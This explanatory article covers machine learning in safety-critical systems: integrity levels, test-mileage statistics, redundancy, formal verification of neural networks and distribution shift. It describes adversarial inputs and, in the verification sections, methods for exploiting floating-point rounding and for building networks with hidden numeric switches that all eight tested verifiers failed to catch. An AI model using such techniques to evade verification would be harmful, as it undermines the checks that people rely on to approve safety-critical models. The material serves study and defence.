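# Machine learning in safety-critical systems: whether it is reliable enough, and how its interaction with the rest of a system creates weaknesses

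## What safety-critical use demands of a learned component

Machine learning makes software by fitting a program's behaviour to data instead of having a programmer write the rules. Engineers now put such software into cars, medical scanners, email filters and industrial robots, usually as one part of a larger machine. The learned component is the part produced by machine learning, and the system is that component together with the sensors, ordinary code, hardware, operators and procedures it works with. Some of these systems can injure or kill people when they fail. Engineers still disagree about whether learned components are reliable enough for such systems, and about how much they expose the rest of the system to attack. Safety engineers had a vocabulary for questions like these long before machine learning existed, and most of it still applies.

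### Risk, and how much of it people accept

A system is safety-critical if its failure can harm people, property or the environment. Aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars are the usual examples. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies committee report, also lists traffic lights, ventilators and chemical plants.

The committee adapted its definitions from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for standards writers published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Harm means injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare reactor meltdown and a common car crash can be compared on one scale. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, whether the hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm.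 Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context, and safety is freedom from any risk above that level, so "safe" never means free of risk. ISO and IEC advise writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" because readers tend to take "safety" as a guarantee.

How much risk is tolerable depends on the use. An aircraft's tolerable risk is different when it carries paying passengers than when it is in military service, and the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than any airline could today. Commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. The National Academies calculate that, at that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

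### Integrity levels, operational domains and safety cases

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SILs) to turn a tolerable risk into a requirement engineers can build to. In a worked example from IEC (2022), the standard's publisher, a hazard would kill one person about once in 10 years if nothing guarded against it. A safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 makes that about once in 800 years. This puts the function in SIL 1, the lowest level, which covers factors between 10 and 100. Each further level is ten times more demanding.

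The level belongs to a function and not to a part. A camera or a neural network has no SIL of its own, while "stop for a person in the lane" could have one. The National Academies give traffic lights as a plausible SIL 1 case and the electronic flight controls of an aircraft as SIL 4. The standard puts numbers on the levels in two ways, which Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, tabulates:

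| Level | Function needed at most once a year: chance that it fails when needed | Function in frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These numbers apply to hardware that fails at random. The software company itemis explains in its glossary that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a mistake in the specification or the code, so the standard addresses such mistakes by demanding a stricter development process at each higher level. A learned component fits this scheme badly because it is software, but its developers describe it with an error rate.

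Any such promise holds only under stated conditions, which are called the operational domain. This domain can grow, as it has for the driverless-taxi company Waymo. California's Department of Motor Vehicles at one stage allowed Waymo to run a commercial service in parts of two counties, on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, in rain and light fog. Waymo (2026) now lists every type of road, from freeways to driveways, and every speed limit in its domain. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved the company's passenger safety plan for a larger part of the state. Evidence from the old domain does not automatically cover the new one. For example, driving well at 40 mph in light fog is little evidence that a car will drive well at 70 mph.

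A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) defines the safety case for a driverless car as the company's formal explanation of how it determined that the car could go on public roads without a human driver. Waymo's safety case aims to establish "absence of unreasonable risk", the industry's working definition of safety. Waymo (2025) has published the twelve acceptance criteria it applies before a release.

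### How a learned component differs from specified software

Traditional safety engineering starts from a written requirement and checks the finished product against it. IEC gives the example of a requirement anyone can test, that a valve must open within 2 seconds once the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Even so, things most often go wrong when the requirement is written. IEC cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents that traced 44 percent to the specification.

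Nobody writes a full specification for a learned component. For example, no engineer can state what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels. Developers instead collect images, label the pedestrians, and run an algorithm that adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters to reduce a "loss function", a measure of the model's mistakes on those images. The data take the place of the specification, which causes several difficulties.

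The model always has some error. Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and even zero loss on the training images would not guarantee a correct output on a new image. The National Academies note that statistical guarantees exist but rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

No one knows exactly what the training data cover. An image contains so many pixel values that every new image is far from every old one when compared pixel by pixel, so "similar to the training data" has no clear boundary. A reviewer can read conventional braking code line by line and notice a case the programmer forgot, but a gap in a neural network's training is not visible in its parameters.

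A model becomes less reliable when the data it meets in use differ from the data it learned from. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. The National Academies describe a racing drone, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second but lost easily to human champions after a small change to the track. Similarly, some medical models trained on one make of MRI scanner lost accuracy on another. It is also hard with current methods to tell whether the training data cover a given input well, so a model may give no warning that an input is unlike those it learned from.

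An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately chosen or altered to make a learned component err. For example, researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a school bus, and AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled it an ostrich, though the picture looked unchanged to a human. This works because images contain so many values. A picture 224 pixels square has about 150,000 colour values, and changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the model's output if they all shift it in the same direction. In 2018, researchers used stickers on physical stop signs to make a model classify them as speed limit signs.

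How worrying either result is depends on the threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. The altered photograph requires an attacker who can edit the image after the camera takes it, while the stickers only require someone who can reach the sign.

### From camera to brakes

A driverless car makes a good running example, because it joins learned and conventional parts in a chain:

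1. A camera records images many times a second.
2. An object detector, which is a learned component, draws a box around each road user and labels it.
3. A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next and estimates each object's speed.
4. A path predictor estimates where each object will go.
5. A planner chooses a path for the car.
6. A controller turns that path into steering and braking.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, built a similar chain in a driving simulator, with a laser scanner in place of the camera. The planner received only objects that the tracker had followed for four consecutive frames. Under this rule, two detectors with the same miss rate can differ in how safe they make the car. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians 5 percent of the time, at random across frames. A newly visible pedestrian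 then reaches the planner at the first opportunity with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, and almost certainly soon afterwards. A false detection that lasts one frame never reaches the planner, so the car doesn't brake for it. Now suppose the detector misses only one pedestrian in twenty, but misses that person in every frame, perhaps because of unusual clothing. Its miss rate is still 5 percent, but no tracker can recover those people, and the car may hit them.

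There is some experimental evidence that a learned component can become safer while its standard accuracy score falls slightly. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* that standard scores treat a box drawn around an obstacle the same whether it is too far away or too near, although the first error makes a car brake late and the second makes it brake early. They retrained a driving model with a penalty that gave more weight to the side of an obstacle nearest the car. Its standard detection score fell from 52.43 to 51.46 percent, while its collision rate fell from 0.111 to 0.078 percent, averaged over ten training runs. The test used recorded drives, in which other traffic cannot react, so the result concerns planned paths and not crashes on a road.

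Accuracy still matters, though. Schreier and colleagues ran 16 detectors through their simulated chain and found a correlation of 0.90 between average precision, the usual accuracy score, and the number of collisions. In its own earlier simulation, Liao's group found a correlation of only 0.70 for average precision, against 0.93 for a safety-weighted score it had designed. Schreier's sample may explain part of the difference. The 16 detectors were eight designs, each tested half-trained and fully trained, and a wide spread in quality tends to raise a correlation. All 16 also fed the same planner.

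*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors change the planner's output. Schreier and colleagues tried two such measures, and both did worse than plain average precision, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.65. Giving more weight to nearby objects did better, at 0.96. A good accuracy score is therefore a reasonable way to rank detectors, but it can't be used to predict how often the car will crash, because even a perfect correlation establishes only the order of the detectors.

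Driving systems in cars on the road don't divide as neatly as the six steps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that fuses camera, laser and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path, with the parts trained together. A separate layer checks each path before the car follows it. This layer is a runtime monitor, an independent check during use that can trigger a safe fallback. Tesla went further and replaced its older code with a single "end-to-end" network, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's model still produces explicit objects along the way, partly so that the company can check them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues against a pure end-to-end system partly because its decisions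 are hard to understand.

### Five percent and one in a billion

The National Academies' committee describes a large gap between error rates in machine learning and in safety engineering. An error rate of 5 percent is considered excellent on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model names the object in a photograph, while critical subsystems under IEC 61508 can have failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The committee calls the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

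The two numbers have different units, which the committee does not mention. The ImageNet figure is errors per image. The figure in the standard, for a function in constant use, is dangerous failures per hour. (The committee also writes its target as 99.99999999 percent, which is one failure in ten billion.) Getting from one unit to the other takes two more quantities:

dangerous failures per hour = images per hour × errors per image × share of errors that lead to a dangerous failure

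A camera that delivers 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour. With a 5 percent error rate, the detector makes 1,800 errors an hour. To keep the rate of dangerous failures at 10⁻⁹ per hour, no more than one error in 1.8 trillion could turn into a dangerous failure. That fraction is hard to estimate because it depends on the tracker, the planner, the other sensors and the traffic, and because errors cluster. Many ImageNet errors, such as confusing two breeds of dog, would be harmless in a car.

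Even so, halving the detector's error rate would only halve the result, leaving it many orders of magnitude short of 10⁻⁹, so most of the reduction has to come from the rest of the system. That figure is the strictest end of the strictest level, which the committee associates with flight controls. Whether a driverless car must meet it depends on what risk the public will tolerate on roads where human drivers already kill people.

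### With and without an attacker

At least in principle, engineers can measure how often the system fails in a given operational domain when nobody is attacking it, by counting the dangerous failures over enough hours of ordinary use.

How often a failure occurs by chance does not predict how often it will occur under attack. A pattern that would turn up by chance on one road sign in a billion turns up whenever a person prints it and sticks it there. The processing chain also absorbs these errors less well, because a tracker can smooth over scattered misses but a sticker is present in every frame. Safety then depends on the threat model and the work factor, meaning the effort and resources an attacker needs to succeed. A fleet could drive for years without meeting such a sign, so its crash record would not show what happens when it does.

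Standards bodies also keep the two questions apart. The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. IEC's draft requires engineers to consider malevolent action when they analyse hazards and risks, but sets no further requirements for dealing with it and refers them to separate security standards.

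## What testing and mathematical proof can establish before deployment

Before releasing a system, developers can test it or try to prove mathematically that part of it behaves as required. Testing covers only the cases they run, so they must test longer to rule out rarer failures. A proof can cover an unlimited number of cases, but only for a property that developers can state mathematically.

### How long a test must run

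Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, where a trial might be a mile of driving or an hour of flight, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that the system gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below p need a run so long that a system with failure rate p would survive it at most 5 percent of the time:

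(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n has to be at least about 3/p.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research organisation RAND. Their benchmarks were the 2013 US rates of road crashes, injuries and deaths. The table shows their results alongside two other requirements.

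| Claim to support with 95 percent confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Fewer than 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Fewer than 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Fewer than 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

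The testing in the first row is feasible. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that under British nuclear guidelines, engineers could assume a rate no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety software. A reactor's emergency shutdown software acts only when something else has gone wrong, and engineers can simulate 30,000 of these emergencies.

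If 100 cars drove day and night at an average of 25 mph, they would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance in the road-death row. Accepting 50 percent confidence, as Kalra and Paddock note carmakers sometimes do when they test components, would cut that distance to about 64 million miles.

No test run in real time could establish the failure rate in the last row. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, works through an even stricter case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A single copy of the system would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed, and 10,000 copies running side by side would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical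 testing for software at SIL 4 but also recognises that it can hardly demonstrate such low failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini explain the one-in-a-billion requirement with a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. If a system fails once in a billion hours, it has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once across the fleet in that time, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

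A good system can also fail a test that allows no failures. A car that killed people at half the human rate would have a 78 percent chance of causing at least one death in 275 million miles, and so of failing. A test that allows for some deaths requires far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a study would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same 100 cars, to have an 80 percent chance of showing that a car's death rate is 20 percent below the human rate, if it is.

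Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by 2026, so fleets can now cover distances that were infeasible in 2016. But they do so while carrying passengers, so this evidence comes after deployment.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure. This requires that the software stays the same, that the test conditions match those of later use, and that one trial's outcome does not affect the next.

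Updates violate the first condition, so strictly, every new version resets the count of failure-free miles to zero. Developers usually argue that an update is a small improvement to software they already trust. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a faulty repair could make software worse by any amount, and that only another long run without failure would show that it hadn't. The developers' argument is even weaker for a neural network, because retraining can change every parameter at once, leaving no identifiable part unchanged.

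Repairing faults as developers find them and extrapolating the improvement does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to published data from six programs, assuming that each repair cut the failure rate by a constant factor. Even on that assumption, finding the last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In one set of large programs that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

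Expanding to a new city breaks the second condition. Suppose a company tests its cars where it never snows, then expands to a place where 1 percent of driving is on snow. If the cars are 100 times as deadly on snow, that 1 percent roughly doubles their overall death rate, and the earlier tests would not have revealed this. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another, because nobody could say how "stressful" an environment is for a piece of software. Engineers can load a bridge beyond its expected traffic and infer that it will hold lighter loads, but software has no comparable scale because it fails on particular combinations of inputs.

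Attackers violate both the assumption that trials are independent and the assumption that test conditions match use. An attacker who finds one image that a detector misreads can show it to every car in the fleet on the same day. Even without an attacker, miles driven are less independent than they seem, because a thousand cars running the same software in the same storm can all make the same mistake. Similarly, ten successive images of one pedestrian are closer to one trial than to ten.

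### Prior evidence, simulation and minor crashes

One objection to these numbers is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. A developer may have years of experience with a similar product, and Bayesian statistics can take that experience into account. An engineer states what she believes about the failure rate before the test, and a formula updates that belief with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini worked this out for a test that runs t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that the system survives a further t hours is

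((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

where a and b describe the engineer's prior belief. With a = 1, b works like a credit of failure-free hours granted before the test begins. An engineer with no credit (b = 0) who sees 1,000 hours without failure should put the odds of another 1,000 at fifty-fifty. She can be 95 percent sure of only the next 53 hours. If she needs even odds of surviving a million hours and can test for only 1,000, she must start with a credit of 999,000. Almost all of her confidence then comes from what she believed beforehand.

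Any credit given to a development method therefore needs its own evidence, and a good record is weaker evidence than one might expect. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a chance of 11/12, or about 92 percent, that the next product will be reliable enough too. That leaves an 8 percent chance that it won't be.

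Simulation looks more promising because it can run faster than real time. A thousand computers, each simulating driving at 1,000 times real speed, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. Butler and Finelli accepted that faster-than-real-time testing can work for slow systems. For example, a program that handles one input a day, and needs a tenth of a second for each, could be tested to their standard in 1.3 years. They added that somebody must also decide whether each answer was correct, which can take longer than producing it.

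For a driverless car, though, a simulation result holds only for the simulated world. If the simulator's programmers left out something that causes fatal crashes, such as glare from a wet road at sunset, more simulated hours will not reveal it. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, developers would need to show that the omitted conditions cause failures less often than that, which they can learn only from real driving. Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with simulation and staged scenarios, but conclude that even with these it may be impossible to establish the safety of driverless cars before their release.

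The most practical alternative to counting deaths is to count more frequent events. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a 20 percent improvement takes 65 million miles of driving for reported crashes and 11 billion for deaths. The weakness is that fewer crashes may not mean fewer deaths. Their data had one death for about every 174 reported crashes, but that ratio is for human drivers and may not hold for driverless cars. If a driverless car crashed half as often but each crash were three times as likely to kill, deaths would rise by 50 percent. Crash counts are still good evidence about minor crashes, and counting injuries is a reasonable compromise because they are both serious and fairly common.

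### Redundancy and shared failures

Engineers can combine several parts when they can't show that any single one is reliable enough. Suppose the driverless car's detector, with its 5 percent miss rate, endangers the car only if it misses the same person ten times in a row. The probability of that is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, if the misses are independent, but it stays at 5 percent if they always occur together.

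Real detectors fall between these extremes, and even a slight tendency for misses to occur together greatly increases the risk. Suppose the detector consistently misses just one pedestrian in 10,000. The chance of ten misses in a row is then at least one in 10,000, a billion times higher than if misses were independent. Adding more images doesn't help, because it reduces only the risk from independent misses, which was already negligible.

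The general rule for two failures A and B is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Multiplying the two separate failure rates is correct only if B is no more likely when A has happened. Engineers can often justify this assumption for electronic parts that wear out by giving each part its own power supply and casing. It is much harder to justify for design mistakes.

In an example from Butler and Finelli, different teams write three programs for the same task, and a vote decides the output. Each program runs once a second and is wrong once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, the probability that the vote goes wrong is about one in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, it could be as high as about 1 percent per hour.

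Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. They had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 percent of them. Versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this work by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that using separately written versions gives some gain over a single version, but the gain is smaller than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

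Littlewood and Strigini explain why separately built versions tend to fail on the same inputs, even when the teams never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is probably hard, and the next version is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose 90 percent of images are easy, and a detector misses the pedestrian in 1 percent of them, while the other 10 percent are hard and it misses 41 percent. Its overall miss rate is 5 percent. If two such detectors failed independently, both would miss the pedestrian in 0.25 percent of images. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or 1.7 percent, nearly seven times higher. Two neural networks trained on the same images probably do worse than this, because they also share any gaps in those images.

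Ordinary testing may not reveal that versions tend to fail together. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

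The same rule applies to a learned component and its runtime monitor:

dangerous failures per hour = component failures per hour × share of those failures that the monitor misses

If the component fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, the pair fails once in a million hours. This calculation holds only if the monitor's miss rate is its rate on the component's actual failures. A monitor that checks the same camera image may work well on ordinary days but miss a failure in the fog that caused it. The simplest monitor, which hands over control when the model's reported confidence is low, is especially doubtful. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, note that the probability a neural network attaches to its answer does not fully represent its uncertainty, so it can't guarantee a warning before a failure.

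Measuring the monitor separately saves no testing time if engineers use only real failures. To show that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000, they need it to catch all of about 3,000 component failures. At one failure per 1,000 hours, collecting those takes 3 million hours, as long as testing the component and monitor together for a rate of one failure per million hours. Engineers can create artificial failures much faster, but then they have to argue that these resemble real ones.

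A monitor's advantage is that it can be much simpler than the component it watches. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions into separate, simple subsystems because people can analyse a simple design more thoroughly and, in the best case, prove it correct.

### Proving a property of a small network

Verification of a neural network means proving that its output satisfies some condition for every input in a given range. A very small example shows how this works. Suppose a network decides whether a car should brake, and it brakes whenever its output, s, is above zero. It has two inputs, the closing speed x and the nearness of the obstacle y, on scales where the range from 0 to 1 covers the situations in which the car must brake. It has two hidden neurons of the most common kind, called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero:

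h₁ = max(0, x + y)

h₂ = max(0, x − y)

s = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

Verification then goes as follows.

1. **State the property.** For every x and y between 0 and 1, s must be above 0.
2. **Bound the first layer.** The sum x + y lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x − y lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. **Bound the output.** The lowest value of s that these bounds allow is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. This is below zero, so there is no proof yet. There is no counterexample either, because h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, while h₂ is 1 only when x is 1. The two can't happen together.
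4. **Split into cases.** If x is at most y, then h₂ is 0 and s = x + y + 0.5, which is at least 0.5. If x is greater than y, then s = (x + y) − (x − y) + 0.5 = 2y + 0.5, which is again at least 0.5.
5. **Conclude.** The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

If the last constant had been −0.25 instead of 0.5, the same procedure would have found a counterexample. At x = 1 and y = 0, the output would be −0.25 and the car would not brake.

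A verifier is sound if everything it reports as true is true, and complete if it can also confirm every true property. Steps 2 and 3 alone make a fast verifier that is sound but incomplete, so it sometimes stops without an answer. Adding step 4 makes it complete but can make it much slower, because each neuron that might be either on or off doubles the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good tools avoid most of these by computing tighter bounds first, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

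### From aircraft advisories to photographs

The classic example of proving properties of a neural network is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early design stored its advice in a very large table, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in far less memory. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and takes five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. In 2017 Katz and colleagues built a verifier called Reluplex and used it to prove that most of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is near, straight ahead and approaching. They also found counterexamples to some other properties.

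ACAS Xu suits verification because its networks are small and their inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can write "near, straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of numbers, but can't describe a pedestrian in a photograph that way. Mohseni and colleagues consider complete verification infeasible for images and video, while networks that read a few simple sensors avoid most of the difficulty.

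For images, researchers therefore prove a narrower property called local robustness. They prove that the network's label for one particular photograph stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount, usually written ε.

An annual competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), shows progress on both kinds of problem. Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, on 16 regular and 9 additional sets of problems, which ranged from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Each set could take at most six hours, enough for 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and combines fast bounds on each layer with splitting into cases, as in the example above. Another tool, NNV, has a statistical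 method that handles larger networks better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The next competition was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon (VNN-COMP, *7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, 2026).

The scope of a proof matters as well as the size of the network, because a proof about a huge network may still cover only one photograph and its near copies. Whether a proof succeeds also depends heavily on the images. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained small networks to be robust. For handwritten digits, they could prove robustness on 94.6 percent of test images when each pixel could change by up to 10 percent of the brightness range. For small colour photographs, the figure was 44.7 percent, even though each pixel could change by less than 1 percent. A car's camera takes larger and more varied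 pictures than those in either test.

Some researchers verify the network together with equations for the machine it controls. Kaulen and colleagues give the example of a car that must keep a safe distance for some period. This is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, because a single wrong output may be harmless while a series of slightly wrong ones may cause harm. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 problems of this kind in a separate competition.

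### Where the running system departs from the proof

Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment rather than to the product running in the real world. For a neural network, that description can differ from reality in at least three places.

The property being proved may omit an important requirement. The small braking network above provably brakes in every dangerous situation, but it might also brake on an empty motorway, because the property does not forbid that. Local robustness usually requires only that the label stay the same under small changes to all the pixels, so a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can still be provably robust. A sticker on a sign changes a few pixels by a lot, so such a proof does not protect against an attacker who uses stickers.

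Proofs about a neural network usually do not cover the sensors that supply its inputs. The ACAS Xu proofs, for example, start from the five numbers the network receives. If the radar overstates the distance to another aircraft, the network may wrongly advise "clear of conflict" without violating the proven property. Engineers can widen the input ranges to allow for known measurement errors, but this makes the property harder to prove. It also does not help when the radar fails to detect an aircraft, because the network then receives no input for it.

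Arithmetic is the least obvious gap. A proof normally treats the network's numbers as exact, while computers round them after each step. Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only where a network is almost undecided between two answers. Jia and Rinard showed how to find such places on purpose:

1. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove it robust.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer.
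3. They added random changes of less than a millionth of the brightness range until rounding errors tipped the network over.

The result was an image that the verifier had ruled out. They tried this on 32 images from each of the two collections, using five common ways of carrying out the network's calculations, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest method, which also rounds least accurately, accounted for 32 of these successes. The starting images were artificial, since the researchers had adjusted their brightness to make them borderline. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) removed this limitation with similar attacks that start from unaltered test images.

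Jia and Rinard warn that rounding errors can invalidate a robustness proof even if it covers a slightly larger change than necessary as a safety margin, because an attacker who designs the network can magnify those errors. They find it more promising to restrict the network to coarse, evenly spaced numbers, so that rounding the result removes the error completely.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that some verifiers handle rounding carefully but bound only the output the network would give with exact arithmetic. The network can give a different output on a real computer. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 1, but a computer using the common 32-bit floating-point format gets 0 because it cannot store 16,777,217 and rounds it down. The order of the additions also affects the result, and that order can change with the hardware, the software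 library or the number of images processed at once.

The researchers built networks with a hidden neuron that computes a sum of this kind and uses the result as a switch. One network read handwritten digits with 98.11 percent accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics processor, misread almost every digit when it received them one at a time but read almost all of them correctly in batches of ten.

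The researchers then gave these networks to eight verifiers. A reliable verifier should have certified none of them. All eight missed the switch that depended on number format. All eight caught the easiest of three switches that depended on the order of addition, four caught the second, and none caught the third. None of the eight computing environments the researchers tried triggered that third switch, so its danger remains theoretical. One of the eight verifiers, β-CROWN, is part of the method behind the 2025 competition winner.

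Competition scoring might not expose such errors. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the correct answer to a problem is usually unknown, so when tools disagree, the judges run the proposed counterexample through the network. If it works, the tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points, whereas a correct answer earns 10. But if every tool wrongly reports a proof, the judges have no counterexample to test.

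The switches in Szász's experiment require an attacker who supplies the network. That is a realistic concern for a company that buys a trained model and relies on a verifier to approve it. For a company that trains its own network and worries about accidents, rounding is probably a much smaller risk than a badly chosen property or a faulty sensor.

Szász and colleagues describe a case in which existing methods would work, though they do not offer a general solution. If the computer always performs the same additions in the same order, and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding, the verifier's bounds hold for the network that actually runs. A small dedicated processor in an aircraft can meet this condition more easily than a graphics processor that reorders its sums depending on how many images arrive at once.

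## Laboratory tests of models when conditions change

A proof or a long test run covers a model only under stated conditions. To see what happens when conditions change, researchers train a model on data from some sources, such as a few hospitals, one type of camera or one season. They then score it on held-back examples from those sources and on examples from a source not used in training. The drop in score measures the effect of the distribution shift.

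### Measuring the drop

Some of these tests split a single test set into groups, for example by skin type, and compare the scores. Others use a new test set that differs in a known way. Still others change one detail of each example, such as the spelling of a word, and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

A model may score lower on data from a new source because of the shift, or because the new examples are harder for any model. Researchers can check for the second cause by training another model on data from the new source. If that model does well there, the shift explains the drop.

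In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the procedure behind the original. Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it, although the team had not tried to make the images harder. In the same year Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which adds blur, snow, pixelation and other distortions to the standard test images. WILDS, a collection of datasets from 2021, came closer to real use. One of its tasks is identifying tumour tissue in microscope slides. A standard model's accuracy on this task fell from about 93 percent at the hospitals that supplied its training data to about 70 percent at a new one.

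Larger models trained on more data lose less accuracy when conditions change, though the advantage varies between tests. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares 50 trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 30 of BiT, a larger model first trained on a much larger collection of images. The table gives their average accuracy in percent, ± the standard deviation between copies.

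| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in varied settings) | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's score by 56 points and BiT's by 31, but changing the brightness lowered both scores by almost the same amount, 15 and 14 points. Both models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

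The performance of newer multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text, also depends on how they receive their input. *ComponentBench* (2026) tested four small models from Google and OpenAI on operating web pages, either from the screen image alone or with a richer set of browser tools. All four did worse with the image alone.

To turn a measured drop into a failure rate in use, engineers need to know how often the tested condition occurs. If a fraction f of all images has the problem, then

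overall accuracy = (1 − f) × ordinary accuracy + f × accuracy under the changed condition

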